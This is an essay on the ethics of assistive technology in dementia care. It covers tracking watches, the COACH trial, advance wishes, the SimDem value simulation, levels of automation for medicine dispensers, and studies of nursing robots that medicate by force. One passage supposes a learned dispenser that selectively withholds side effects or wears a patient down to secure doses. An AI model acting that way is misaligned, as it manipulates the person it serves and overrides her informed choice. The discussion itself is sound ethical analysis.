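An average is less neutral than it sounds, because it depends heavily on an arbitrary choice by whoever prepares the data about what number to use for "never". If "never" counts as ten failed prompts, the average is (6 × 1 + 4 × 10) ÷ 10, or 4.6. If it counts as twenty, the average is 8.6. A watch that calls after five failed prompts also suits nobody. A majority vote doesn't require a number for "never", but it overrules the four people who chose it. Schicktanz and colleagues expect that a machine that learns morality from many cases may likewise level out differences between moral opinions.

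A negotiated compromise can use information that a vote or an average leaves out. For example, the four may object mainly to daytime calls, while the six may worry mainly about the stairs. To bargain well, they need to know what each option would do. Schicktanz and colleagues doubt that people can easily foresee how an abstract choice, such as the number of prompts before a call, will affect their daily lives, so they propose testing compromises in a computer simulation first. In their simulation, a watch that waited longer before calling saved nurses' time but left disoriented residents without a guide for longer. Such results can inform a negotiation, but people who are absent from the negotiation still lose, and in dementia care these are likely to be the residents with the most severe impairments.

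Personal settings are the most direct way to respect both outlooks. Köhler and colleagues suggest a modular system from which people select the kinds of support and monitoring they need. *Value preference profiles and ethical compliance quantification* proposes letting users choose the ready-made value profile that fits them best, which is less work than setting every function separately. Both ideas work well for settings that affect only the wearer, such as the voice that gives directions.

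Nurse calls are different because the residents share the nurses. If six watches call at the first mistake, the four residents who wanted no calls may wait longer for help with something else. The home may also refuse to offer a setting without calls because it fears liability, and Schicktanz and colleagues ask how free users are to choose given such legal limits. A resident with the relational outlook can choose tracking for herself, but her willingness to have others tracked cannot count as their consent.

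### Findings that would favour one answer

Some of this dispute is about rights, which no experiment can settle. If people are entitled to choose how they live, evidence that ethicists choose better does not remove that right. But several of the arguments depend on facts that researchers could establish.

Researchers could test the claim that ethicists judge better by asking many ethicists, nurses and older people to judge the same care cases separately. The claim would gain support if the ethicists agreed with each other much more closely than the nurses or older people did, and if those groups came to share the ethicists' verdicts after hearing the reasons. If the ethicists instead divided according to the theories they already held, Misselhorn's doubt about their expertise would be justified.

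To find out whether disagreement comes from misjudging a device or from wanting different things, researchers could lend the watch to residents for three months and question them and their relatives before and after. A common setting based on experienced users' judgements would be reasonable if most of their differences disappeared, but lasting differences would favour personal settings.

Researchers could study adaptive preferences by giving a group of people a questionnaire and having half of them also take part in a discussion with an ethicist. If that half asked for more than the others and still wanted it months later, the case for discussion would be much stronger. If their requests soon shrank again, they may only have been agreeing with the ethicist.

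A home with a shared service could let residents choose their own settings and record how long everyone waits for a nurse. This simple measurement might be the most useful one. If the waiting times hardly changed, the home would lose its best reason for imposing one rule on all ten residents.

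## When users cannot say what they want

Questionnaires, group discussions and personal settings require residents to say what they want, which becomes harder as dementia progresses. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course of Alzheimer's disease. In the early stage, people forget recent events and search for words, but they can usually wash and dress by themselves. In the middle stage, they lose track of time and place, need step-by-step help and sometimes refuse care. In the late stage, they may speak only single words or not at all.

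Schicktanz and colleagues' claim that people with dementia cannot give designers detailed comments is too sweeping, since the two outlooks on tracking in their own project came from interviews with people with dementia. But those interviews could not include people who no longer speak, and they may be the people whom a prompting or tracking device affects most.

### The COACH trial in Toronto

Schicktanz and colleagues argue that testing prototypes on people with dementia can be unethical. As evidence, they point to COACH, a handwashing prompter that in some cases produced only fear and anger, but the trial they cite had more mixed results.

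In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) tested COACH with six care home residents, five with moderate dementia and one with severe dementia. A camera tracked the resident's hands and the towel. If a resident got stuck or made a mistake, COACH played a recorded prompt, then a more detailed one, sometimes with a video, and finally called a caregiver. Each resident had 40 sessions over eight weeks, alternating between ten without COACH and ten with it.

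With COACH, the five residents with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without human help, compared with 4.4 before. The caregiver had to intervene 0.6 times per session instead of 1.7. Two of the residents had already needed almost no help, so most of the gain came from the other three. The prompts may not explain all of the gain, because residents completed the step after only 30 of the 147 correct prompts. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH may have helped by waiting, because people sometimes resumed by themselves after a pause that most caregivers would have interrupted.

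COACH also gave 152 unnecessary prompts. Of these, 107 told residents to use the soap, and more than half of those came after the resident had finished washing. The developers had made the system gradually revert to treating the hands as dirty, so that it could recover if it had wrongly classified them as clean. As a result, a resident who dried her hands slowly might be told to use the soap. One woman would ask what she had done, and then tell COACH to "Shut up".

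Mihailidis and colleagues report irritation and confusion but no "significant upset", and they do not mention fear. In *Affectively Aligned Assistive Technology for Persons with Dementia*, a later paper from the same line of research, Joshi, König and colleagues (2017) say more strongly that COACH's failures led to confusion or agitation in some cases. The device angered some users, but the trial does not support the claim that it only angered them.

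### Consent, refusals and trials

The residents' substitute decision makers consented to the trial in writing. A daughter who signs such a form can judge whether the risks are acceptable and whether her mother would once have agreed, but she cannot know how her mother will feel in the 23rd session. Research participants can normally withdraw at any time, but this right is of little use to someone who does not remember being in a study. The Toronto researchers had a caregiver watch from the corridor and step in if a resident became upset, which gave residents some protection that did not depend on memory.

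Stated preferences were also hard to use. An 89-year-old woman washed her hands competently but left out the soap. When COACH prompted her to use it, she often replied, "No thank you, I don't want to." Mihailidis and colleagues took this as evidence that she had understood the prompt. They concluded that she might be a poor candidate for the device, since she used soap only when a human caregiver told her to. One of their scales gives a score of zero both for refusing a step and for not attempting it.

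A care home has good reasons to want its residents to use soap, but a resident who ignores the soap may dislike it or object to taking instructions from a screen. Neither reason would mean that she was unable to use it. A system that learns from behaviour can also mistake refusal for inability. COACH used each resident's reactions to estimate how impaired and responsive she was, and adjusted the detail of its prompts accordingly. A resident who ignored the soap because she did not want it could therefore get a fuller explanation of how to use it.

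Trial results can also go out of date quickly. The resident with severe dementia completed the step after five of 33 correct prompts in the first block with COACH and after none of 40 in the second. Her score on a common 30-point test of cognitive ability fell from 5 to 3 during the study, while another resident's rose from 12 to 18. A team that tested the device only in the first month would have thought it slightly useful to her and missed that it soon stopped helping.

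Giving up trials would not protect residents, however. The engineers who designed the drift back to dirty hands presumably thought it was sensible, and they decided to correct it only after watching people dry their hands. If they had sold COACH untested, many more residents would have put up with the fault.

### Early involvement and methods without words

The simplest response is to involve people while they can still speak for themselves. In their scoping review, *Patient and Public Involvement in Technology-Related Dementia Research*, Kirby, Lai and colleagues (2024) regard such involvement as necessary for effective and ethical research, although it may seem harder with people who have dementia.

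Researchers often leave people with dementia out of the design process or involve them late. *Cognitive Reablement Using Digital Voice Assistants for People Living With Dementia*, a co-design study from Australia, cites a review in which only 14% of studies of supportive technology actively included people with dementia throughout the design process. *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia*, a systematic review, found that studies of these devices did not commonly report how people with dementia had helped develop them. It cites earlier findings that about half of the studies of supportive technology involved people with dementia when teams were generating ideas, but only a small minority did so before design began. By the time teams are generating ideas, somebody else has usually decided what problem the device should solve.

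That decision matters a great deal for agitation detectors, because an agitated resident may be objecting to something she cannot put into words. A device that alerts staff could help them find the cause, or it could lead them to calm her down without looking for one. People in an earlier stage of dementia could tell the designers which response they would want and what staff should check first.

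The Australian study included people with dementia throughout. It held its sessions online so people across the country could take part without travelling. But every care partner was a spouse who lived with the person, and at least one member of each couple was reasonably good with digital devices. A widow who lives alone and has never used a computer may need a voice assistant more than any of the participants, and would probably want something different from it.

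Some teams work with people in the later stages of dementia by relying less on speech. *Emerging Issues of Intelligent Assistive Technology Use Among People With Dementia* (Vollmer Dahlke and Ory, 2020) describes the LAUGH project, which developed simple handheld objects for people with advanced dementia. The objects used light, vibration, sounds or a person's favourite music. The researchers chose play because it does not depend on remembering facts and nobody can do it wrong. A designer can learn from which objects a person picks up again and which they push away. This works for things people can hold, but it cannot show whether a woman wants her son to see where she goes.

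Watching people use a device can also correct what their relatives expect of them. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia in Completing Activities* tested prompts for everyday tasks in people's homes. Spoken instructions worked better than symbolic sounds, according to both the care partners and the behavioural data. After watching her husband make a sandwich with the help of prompts, one woman planned to help him prepare his own lunch instead of making it for him. If the researchers had only asked her beforehand what he needed, she might have requested a device that did more of the task for him.

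Relatives are often the only people who can explain what a gesture means or what somebody used to enjoy. But they have their own interests, and many caregivers in the German interviews were willing to limit privacy for safety. Vollmer Dahlke and Ory report that researchers in several co-design studies saw a need to separate people with dementia from their caregivers so that those with dementia could express themselves freely. That is hardly possible when a woman needs her husband in the room to be understood. Designers can at least ask him separately what she would have chosen and what he thinks is best for her. If his answers differ, the designers know that he is not simply reporting her wishes when he says what is best for her.

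### Earlier wishes and present wishes

A person can also record her wishes in advance. Someone in the early stage of dementia could train a value profile that the system then keeps fixed. This would work much like an advance directive, a document stating how doctors should treat a person who can no longer decide. However, the profile may conflict with what the person later seems to want.

Suppose Ruth wrote at 70 that nobody should ever track her. At 82 she has dementia, wears the care home's tracking watch contentedly and is pleased whenever a nurse comes to fetch her. Otto agreed to be tracked to spare his daughter worry, but now he pulls the watch off every morning. Following their earlier wishes would take away a watch Ruth likes and make Otto wear one he hates. Following their present wishes would ignore Ruth's considered refusal once she has forgotten it, and give Otto's daughter the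 worry he meant to spare her.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of earlier wishes. He distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. He argued that autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own convictions. Someone with advanced dementia can no longer do this, so her earlier convictions should still guide decisions about her. On this view, Ruth's independence from surveillance may be part of the life she made for herself, and it still matters even though she is content now.

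Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that people cannot foresee what living with dementia will be like for them, so their instructions may rest on a mistake. The decision also affects the person as she is now, with her present pleasures and fears. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's picture of dementia, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and not merely want them, even when they have lost their grasp of their life as a whole. If Otto takes off the watch because he finds it humiliating, he is expressing a value and not just discomfort.

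Most of this debate concerns medical treatment, where a single decision may end a life. Choices about a watch are smaller, and staff can reverse them the next day, which weakens the case for holding Otto to something he agreed to years ago. He knows what the strap feels like and whether he wants a voice telling him where to go, so his present reactions seem the best guide to both. He probably has no present view on how long the company should keep his location data, so his earlier wishes should decide that. By the same reasoning, Ruth could keep the watch, but the home should respect what she wrote as far as possible, for instance by storing no record of her movements and telling her relatives nothing.

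This division will not settle every case. If Otto has walked onto a main road twice, his daughter will say he does not understand the danger, and she may be right. Staff may also be too quick to treat an inconvenient "no" as a symptom.

To find something that lasts through the illness, Joshi and colleagues interviewed 12 care-home residents and 12 caregivers. Their preliminary results suggest that the feelings attached to a person's identity may outlast the memories behind it. A man who managed other people all his life may therefore respond badly to a commanding prompt long after he has forgotten his job. The researchers planned to match the style of COACH's prompts to such identities. But some residents said that they did not need help from the device and did not like it. The researchers modelled these residents as people who expected the device to do nothing, and their theory predicted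 that a resident who felt like a boss would expect the device to beg him to use the soap. The researchers treated these residents' objections as information about how to prompt them, but the objections were also a reason to leave them alone.

### Simulated residents and nurses

The computer simulation that Schicktanz and colleagues propose lets a design team examine some of these choices before anybody has to live with them. The team can rerun it as often as it likes, at little cost and without upsetting anyone.

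The team first describes a small world as a set of variables. For example, a simulated resident has a location, a destination and a state of orientation, and a simulated nurse has a location. Rules then change these variables step by step. One rule might move each person one pace towards her destination if she has not reached it. Many rules involve chance, because people do not always behave alike. The length of the pace may vary, and a resident may lose her way with a certain probability. Two runs with the same starting point can therefore end differently, so the team looks at averages and ranges over many runs.

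The device needs its own model, which includes how reliably its sensors detect what is happening. It also needs a policy, a set of rules for choosing its actions. For the watch, the policy sets how many prompts must fail before the watch calls a nurse.

Last comes the value model, which turns the events of a run into scores. Schicktanz and colleagues call this step ethical compliance quantification. They illustrate it with the floor plan of a care home and two values, efficiency and fairness:

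> efficiency = straight-line distance ÷ distance actually walked
>
> fairness = one person's efficiency ÷ another person's efficiency

If the dining room is 30 metres from two residents and one walks 40 metres to reach it, her efficiency is 0.75. If the other has to walk 60 metres, hers is 0.5. Dividing the lower figure by the higher gives a fairness of about 0.67, where 1 would mean that the floor plan serves both equally well. If someone objects that the detour is much harder on a resident who can barely walk, the team can add a correction for physical fitness and check whether a different floor plan now comes out best.

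A team can change the policy and watch the scores to compare possible designs of the device. It can do the same with the formulas to check whether they express what people mean by a value, and with the behaviour of the simulated people to learn how far the results depend on assumptions about them.

### Two definitions of safety

SimDem, the simulation that Schicktanz and colleagues built for the watch, uses the floor plan of a real nursing home. They based the residents' way-finding on observations of real people. The simulation assigns one probability to the watch detecting disorientation and another to its prompt helping the wearer regain her orientation. The researchers compared policies of calling a nurse after zero to five failed prompts. They also included a home where nurses must notice lost residents themselves and one where nobody helps. They scored 1,809 runs.

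The first definition of unsafe time was the share of time that a resident was disoriented. It counted a disoriented resident as unsafe even when a nurse was walking beside her. This gave the absurd result that calling a nurse immediately was less safe than waiting for five prompts to fail, even though a resident wanders alone for longer if the watch waits.

The repaired definition counts only the time when a resident is disoriented and no nurse is guiding her. In an invented example, the watch under the first policy immediately calls a nurse, who arrives after a minute and walks with the resident for five minutes, so one minute counts. Under the second policy, the watch prompts the resident for four minutes until one of the prompts works, so all four minutes count.

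| Minutes | Call at once | Allow five failed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Disoriented and alone | 1 | 4 |
| Disoriented, with a nurse | 5 | 0 |
| Unsafe by the first definition | 6 | 4 |
| Unsafe by the repaired definition | 1 | 4 |
| Nurse's time | 5 | 0 |

With the corrected definition, SimDem ranked an immediate call as safer than waiting. Relying on nurses alone was less safe than any policy that used a watch, because the nurses first had to discover that somebody was lost. The only less safe option was to give residents no help.

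The second score, which Schicktanz and colleagues call fairness, reflects how much time nurses have left for care other than showing people the way. The watch's policies ranked in the opposite order on this score, so any gain in safety took up more of the nurses' time. Residents were safer with the watch than without it, but nurses had more work because it called them to people they would otherwise not have noticed.

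### What Schicktanz and colleagues claim

Schicktanz and colleagues write that their example is too simple to have much significance for the design of a real watch, so a care home should not use these results to configure its watches. Their main claim is that simulation helps people to work out what they mean by a value, because they have to state their assumptions to write a formula and can then see in the results what those assumptions imply. The absurd ranking supports this claim, since experienced researchers had written a definition of safety that sounded reasonable and could see from a graph that it was wrong.

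They would eventually like to use the same method to find the best policy for a device. This would require simulated events to occur about as often as in real life, and they are confident that SimDem does not meet this requirement. They believe adequate models are possible, and cite successful simulations in more complex fields, such as one of contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic.

They want the method to inform discussions with stakeholders, not replace them, and they still expect trials and individual adjustment once a device exists. They do not claim that the method automatically leads to morally better results or that a machine can make the final judgement. SimDem's residents keep the same values throughout, whereas real people's wishes change as dementia progresses and as they get used to a device. The simulation can therefore show what would happen if Ruth's earlier or present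 wishes were followed, but not which should count.

### Can every value have a score?

Some values seem hard to measure. In the German interviews, care and empathy were central to what people wanted, and it is not obvious what to count. Schicktanz and colleagues regard this as a challenge rather than an objection. If someone claims that a value cannot be quantified, another person can propose a formula, and the sceptic then has to show where it is wrong. If a group cannot agree on any formula, it has found a disagreement that existed before anyone thought of building a machine. A team can also count how often a device breaks a plain requirement, such as "do not repeat a prompt after the resident has said no".

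This is a good answer, but it works only if people can recognise a wrong result. The first definition of safety was easy to reject because everybody already knew that a lost resident is safer with a nurse than without one. People do not agree in the same way on whether giving a woman three prompts respects her dignity more than giving her one. If a formula for dignity favours three, some people will reject the formula and others will accept the result. A team may also keep adjusting its formula until it gives the ranking the team wanted from the start.

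### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

The watch always increases safety in SimDem, which should make a reader slightly suspicious. As Schicktanz and colleagues describe the model, a prompt can succeed or fail, but no simulated resident gets annoyed with the watch or refuses to wear it. The COACH trial suggests that such a model should include both reactions.

The chance that a prompt works also makes a large difference. If each prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row fail is (1 − p)^5. The most responsive resident in the COACH trial completed the step after 60% of correct prompts. At that rate, five prompts would all fail about 1% of the time, compared with 33% at the average rate of 20%. For the woman who responded to none of 40 prompts, waiting for five failures would only cause delay. These figures are not predictions,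 because finding the way to the dining room differs from washing one's hands, and a person who has ignored one prompt will probably ignore the next. But a policy that looks sensible for the average resident could suit hardly anyone in the home.

Newer simulators use language models to make the simulated person speak. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) pairs a simulated person with dementia with a simulated robot caregiver, because its researchers lacked real-world data. A statistical model generates the person's cognitive and emotional states, and a language model turns these into words and behaviour. The robot also uses a language model to assess the person's state. A robot trained this way may become good at interpreting text written by a language model but still misread a frightened person who says nothing.

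Gangaraju and colleagues asked 14 experts in dementia care to test a similar simulator. The experts chose a stage of Alzheimer's disease, a care setting and a task such as dressing, then talked to the simulated person as her caregiver and rated how realistic each reply was. Across 112 replies, they rated the behaviour moderately to highly plausible, though ratings varied with the scenario. Their criticisms fell into six types. Recurrent faults included the simulated person losing track of the task and behaving in ways that did not fit the care setting.

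Gangaraju and colleagues warn that robots may perform well with unrealistic or stereotyped simulated patients and then fail in real care. High ratings from experts would not remove this risk entirely. Experts can judge whether a reply resembles what they expect of people with dementia, but a resident's actual wishes are most useful to a designer when nobody expected them. For example, few experts would have predicted that a woman who washes her hands well would politely decline the soap.

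### Who chooses the scores?

Schicktanz and colleagues based the values in their example on expert interviews, the literature and their own reasoning. According to an earlier version of the paper, they had interviewed 20 experts: nine from technology research and development, nine from healthcare provision or policy, and two from caregivers' associations. Such a group is likely to think of safety and staff time. The published example has no score for privacy, so if a resident wants directions but no messages to third parties, and the watch calls a nurse anyway, she loses nothing on either measure.

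The project also interviewed people with dementia, and a team could add a privacy score based on what they said. The team would then have to decide how much each score matters. In the invented case above, calling a nurse immediately leads to one minute of wandering and takes five minutes of the nurse's time, while waiting leads to four minutes of wandering and takes none of the nurse's time. If a minute of each counts the same, waiting is better, with a total of 4 against 6. If a minute of wandering counts double, calling immediately is better, with a total of 7 against 8. The manager who pays the nurses and the daughter who fears a fall could each get the answer they prefer from the same simulation by changing how much wandering counts.

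The weights should therefore come at least partly from people who may one day wear the watch. Schicktanz and colleagues suggest showing simulated consequences to ethicists, engineers, healthcare providers and patient advocates. People with early dementia could see them too, perhaps as short films of what happens under each policy when a resident gets lost. It is easier to judge such a film than to say how many prompts would be right. Their answers would be advance wishes, so staff would still have to notice if one of them later pulled the watch off every morning.

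## How much the system should decide for itself

Staff can notice that a resident has pulled off her watch only if one of them is there. Much of the appeal of assistive systems is that they work when nobody is there, but the less often people check on a system, the more decisions it makes on its own. Its designers therefore must choose which decisions it may make, as well as whose values it should follow.

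### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of levels of automation, for operators of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten steps run from a person deciding everything to the system deciding alone. Near the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At the next step, it notifies the operator in advance and goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

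A device rarely has a single level of automation. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A watch may track its wearer without help but leave a nurse to choose what to do when the wearer gets lost. A care home learns very little from the label "semi-autonomous" unless the manufacturer also says which decisions the watch makes.

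Four steps are enough to compare the approaches to ethics by design: the system informs, suggests, acts unless stopped, or acts alone.

### One refusal at four levels

University of Twente's *Designing robots with care*, an article about the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe's doctoral research, raises the question of what a robot that dispenses drugs should do if a patient refuses them. Suppose that Agnes, who is physically frail but mentally unimpaired, lives at home with an automatic medicine dispenser. One evening she refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. She understands that complications may follow, though they are unlikely to be very serious. The question is whether to tell her visiting nurse.

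A manufacturer might want to promise Agnes that she can predict what the dispenser will do, that it will suit her, and that somebody will be able to explain its actions and take responsibility for them. How much of this the manufacturer can promise depends on how much the dispenser decides for itself and on how the designers worked. A dispenser designed jointly with people like Agnes may use either rules or learning.

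If the dispenser only informs, it tells Agnes at eight o'clock that her antibiotic is due and at nine that it is still in the tray, but it contacts nobody else. A rule-based dispenser needs little more than a clock for this, so anyone can predict and explain what it does. A learned one could suit her better, for instance by waiting until she has finished her prayers, and its mistakes would mostly be badly timed messages. But if its developers rewarded it for doses taken, it might also learn to mention the complications of missing a dose and leave out the side effects of taking one. If patients helped design the dispenser, they could decide what it may say aloud in front of visitors. Agnes decides whether to take the antibiotic, and she is responsible for that decision as long as the information she received was right.

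If the dispenser sent the same message to the nurse's telephone, it would be at the other end of the scale, because it would have decided that she should know, even if it "only informs" her.

A dispenser that makes suggestions would recommend taking the tablet now or ringing the nurse. A rule-based dispenser can include the doctor's reason, which Agnes can judge for herself, but it will repeat the same advice at every dose unless somebody has written an exception for settled refusals. A learning system might stop after she has declined a few times, or it might find the wording that wears her down. Patients who helped with the design could limit the dispenser to one suggestion per dose. Agnes still decides, but a tired person may follow a confidently worded suggestion because that is easiest, and the people who programmed it then share responsibility for the result.

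If the dispenser acts unless stopped, it announces that it will tell the nurse in ten minutes, and Agnes can cancel. If she says nothing, the message is sent, although she may only be asleep. The same ambiguity caused trouble in ALMI's rule about falls. Predictability matters much more here, because she can use her veto only if she knows how long she has. A rule can give her ten minutes every time, whereas a learned system might shorten the wait to three because she usually cancels quickly, and she could then miss her chance one evening while she is in the bath. Patients and nurses who design the dispenser together are well placed to decide how it should treat silence and whether the nurse can see cancelled messages. The designers are responsible for the length of the wait, because Agnes has not approved a message that she had no real chance to stop.

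EthEl, an earlier program by the Andersons, shows how fixed principles can help when a system acts alone. As Misselhorn describes it, a doctor or nurse enters when a medicine is due, the greatest harm that could come from missing it, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long these effects take to occur. The program calculates how far each duty is fulfilled or violated as time passes. It reminds the patient, or notifies relatives or a medical service, once that becomes the better option. If, to use invented figures, the harm grows steadily to two points over eight hours and one point justifies a notification, the program notifies somebody after four hours. If the harm reaches two points in two hours, it notifies somebody after one hour. If missing the medicine does no harm and loses little benefit, it never notifies anybody. EthEl can therefore take into account how much a missed dose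 matters and how quickly its effects occur, which a device that always calls the doctor after three refusals cannot do.

Agnes could predict all this and still object to it. For a refusal like hers, Misselhorn gives these scores:

| Action | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Keep trying to persuade her | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Persuasion scores two points better on avoiding harm and three points worse on autonomy. The principle that the Andersons' later software derived for elder care prefers any action that is at least one point better on avoiding harm, however much worse it is on autonomy. With these scores, a robot following that principle would keep pressing a competent woman to act against her religion. An investigator could explain exactly why and name the ethicists behind the principle, but the robot's behaviour would still not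 suit her.

A learned system acting alone might treat Agnes better because it has learned from her reactions to earlier reminders, but nobody could guarantee that beforehand. Joint design can ensure that people in her position set limits, for example that the dispenser never contacts her family, but she might not have agreed with those limits. A hybrid could make the level of autonomy a personal setting, so that Agnes might let the dispenser act alone on her heart tablets but only inform her about antibiotics.

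| Level | Rules | Learning | Joint design | Who answers for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Predictable; the same for everyone | Better timing; may select facts that steer her | Patients choose what it says, and in whose hearing | Agnes, if the information was right |
| Suggests | Gives a reason she can check; repeats itself | Adapts to her; may wear her down | Patients limit the suggestions | Agnes, together with whoever programmed the suggestions |
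| Acts unless stopped | The same time to object every evening | A wait that fits her habits; too short on an unusual day | Patients and nurses decide what silence means | Whoever set the wait, unless she had a real chance to cancel |
| Acts alone | An exact explanation; a poor fit in unforeseen cases | The best chance of a fit; the weakest prediction and explanation | Agreed limits; none of the participants is there that evening | The manufacturer, and whoever chose this level |

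### The dispute over moral decisions by machines

Misselhorn thinks that a home robot cannot avoid moral decisions. It helps people stay in their own homes for longer only if carers do not have to supervise it all the time. An unsupervised robot will encounter situations like Agnes's refusal, so it needs some capacity to handle them morally. She adds that full human control would remove the advantages of an autonomous system. She compares such a robot to a chess program, which represents the possible moves and chooses one that its programmers never prescribed. The robot would represent its options and choose by moral criteria. She calls it a moral agent only in a functional sense, because it has no consciousness or free will and cannot bear responsibility.

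Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the best-known attack on this reasoning in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt somebody, so people train it to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's speech and breathing to assess the risk of a heart attack. Lives may depend on Corti, but the human operator makes the decisions, so it counts as a system that informs on the scale used here.

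Where a machine could do harm, they would add safety features or restrict its use. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't normally use chainsaws in nurseries. They respond similarly to the argument that designers cannot foresee everything a complex robot will do. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but this endangers nobody because the program can only play the board game Go. Misselhorn uses the same program to show that designers do not prescribe a system's individual choices. Both points are correct, and together they suggest that what a robot can do matters more than whether its designers can predict each action.

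A dispenser built on this advice might release one dose at a time, keep the rest locked, and inform only Agnes. It would prevent an overdose without any moral reasoning. But someone still chose not to inform the nurse, and that choice has moral consequences. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this, because they object to giving the machine a moral role, not to its designers making moral choices. Schicktanz and colleagues cite earlier work in which van Wynsberghe saw a fundamental need to build moral values into care robots during development.

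The dispute is therefore partly about what "artificial moral agent" means. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), in a joint reply to the critique, use the term both for systems designed to avoid unethical consequences, which would include the locked dispenser, and for systems designed to behave ethically. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve it for robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety without real-time human input. They worry that calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

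The rest of the dispute is about whether safety features can replace moral judgement, and one of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples suggests that in care they often cannot. An old person asks a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine. Fetching it may contribute to a poor decision about health, while refusing restricts the person's freedom. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it is to tell a good robot from a bad one. But a designer who leaves out moral reasoning still has to program some response, and a three-glass limit overrides the drinker's choice even if the manual lists it as a safety feature. Safety features in care frequently stop people from doing what they want, which the guard on a mower seldom does.

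Their solution works best when a person is available, as the operator is on an emergency call. Agnes has nobody with her at three in the morning. They could reply that a system which needs moral judgement should not be in her home, but without it she may no longer be able to live there. Misselhorn wants people to have the option of living at home, though she does not claim that only robots can provide it. She questions the common claim that the shortage of carers makes automation necessary, and suggests letting more people migrate to countries that need care workers. If so, political choices about staffing partly determine how many moral decisions are left to machines.

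Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. Under this wording, a company could still let a language model decide what to do about Agnes's refusal, as long as it didn't advertise the robot as ethical. This gap matters more now that language models can control robots. A limit on the level of automation for particular decisions, such as contacting relatives, would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can test what the device does.

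### What users of feeding robots prefer

Disabled people who tried a feeding robot showed no clear preference for letting it decide more. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, ate pieces of fruit that a robotic arm brought to their mouths on a fork. At the low level of autonomy, they chose how the fork picked up the fruit, how it approached the mouth, and when. In three partly autonomous versions, the robot took over one of these choices. The researchers also showed each of these versions with a deliberate error, and the robot recovered by itself.

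Ratings did not differ significantly between the levels. Participants agreed that the low level took more effort than the fully autonomous robot they had used in an earlier study, but automating a single choice did not noticeably help. On average, they would tolerate errors in picking up food about 30% of the time and in bringing it to the mouth about 25%. None of them noticed the deliberate timing error, a five-second delay. Eight more people, who watched videos of an actor using the robot, showed no significant preference either.

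The six people with more severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings than the other four on the questions about control, effort and daily use. One of the six wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed. A man with milder limitations preferred the robot to act on its own until something went wrong, and then ask him how to proceed.

This is weak support for Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that more autonomy is not always better. Ten people are too few to rule out a real preference. The researchers had also tuned the system so that the users' own choices always worked, which favours the low level of autonomy. Even at that level, the robot planned and carried out every movement. One participant who had steered a robotic arm himself said that eating one piece of fruit that way would take him about 45 minutes, compared with an average of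 a minute and a half in the trials.

People also preferred to control the robot by voice when they ate alone, but with a screen when they ate with somebody else. Researchers at the same university have since tested a feeding robot outside the laboratory, and one man used it at home for five days to feed himself ten meals. When something went wrong, users could recover by changing how much the robot did on its own. This fits the wish to be asked after a failure, though a test in one home is weak evidence of how well the robot would work in others.

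### A robot that medicates by force

A feeding robot brings its user food she has asked for, but a nursing robot could be ordered to give a patient medicine against her will. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied how people judge such a case. Participants in Finland and online read a story set in 2035 in which a doctor orders a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to make sure that an unwilling patient takes a medicine. The nurse has reason to think the medicine is not absolutely necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or respects the refusal. Participants rated the decision on ten items, each from 1 to 7, with higher scores for greater approval.

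| Participants | What else the researchers varied | Robot's score compared with the human's, when the nurse used force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 lower |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 lower if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 library visitors | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 lower if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | Significantly lower overall |

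When the nurse respected the refusal, participants judged the robot no more harshly than the human. They objected more to the robot using force than to its making a moral decision or even disobeying a doctor. For a device like Agnes's dispenser, this suggests letting the system accept a refusal by itself but requiring a person to decide on anything done against the user's will.

That conclusion needs caution because participants might judge differently if the patient would certainly die without the medicine. Their approval also depended on luck, since they rated every decision lower if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, although the story did not say that the decision had caused it. Most were judging a fictional patient's care, not their own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people may accept a technology, such as tracking by their phones, even when it is not acceptable.

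### Oversight without time to watch

Laakasuo and colleagues also read the story of the forceful robot to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. Two thirds held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. When the researchers asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible, but they were adamant that the robot was not. Many also said they could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons.

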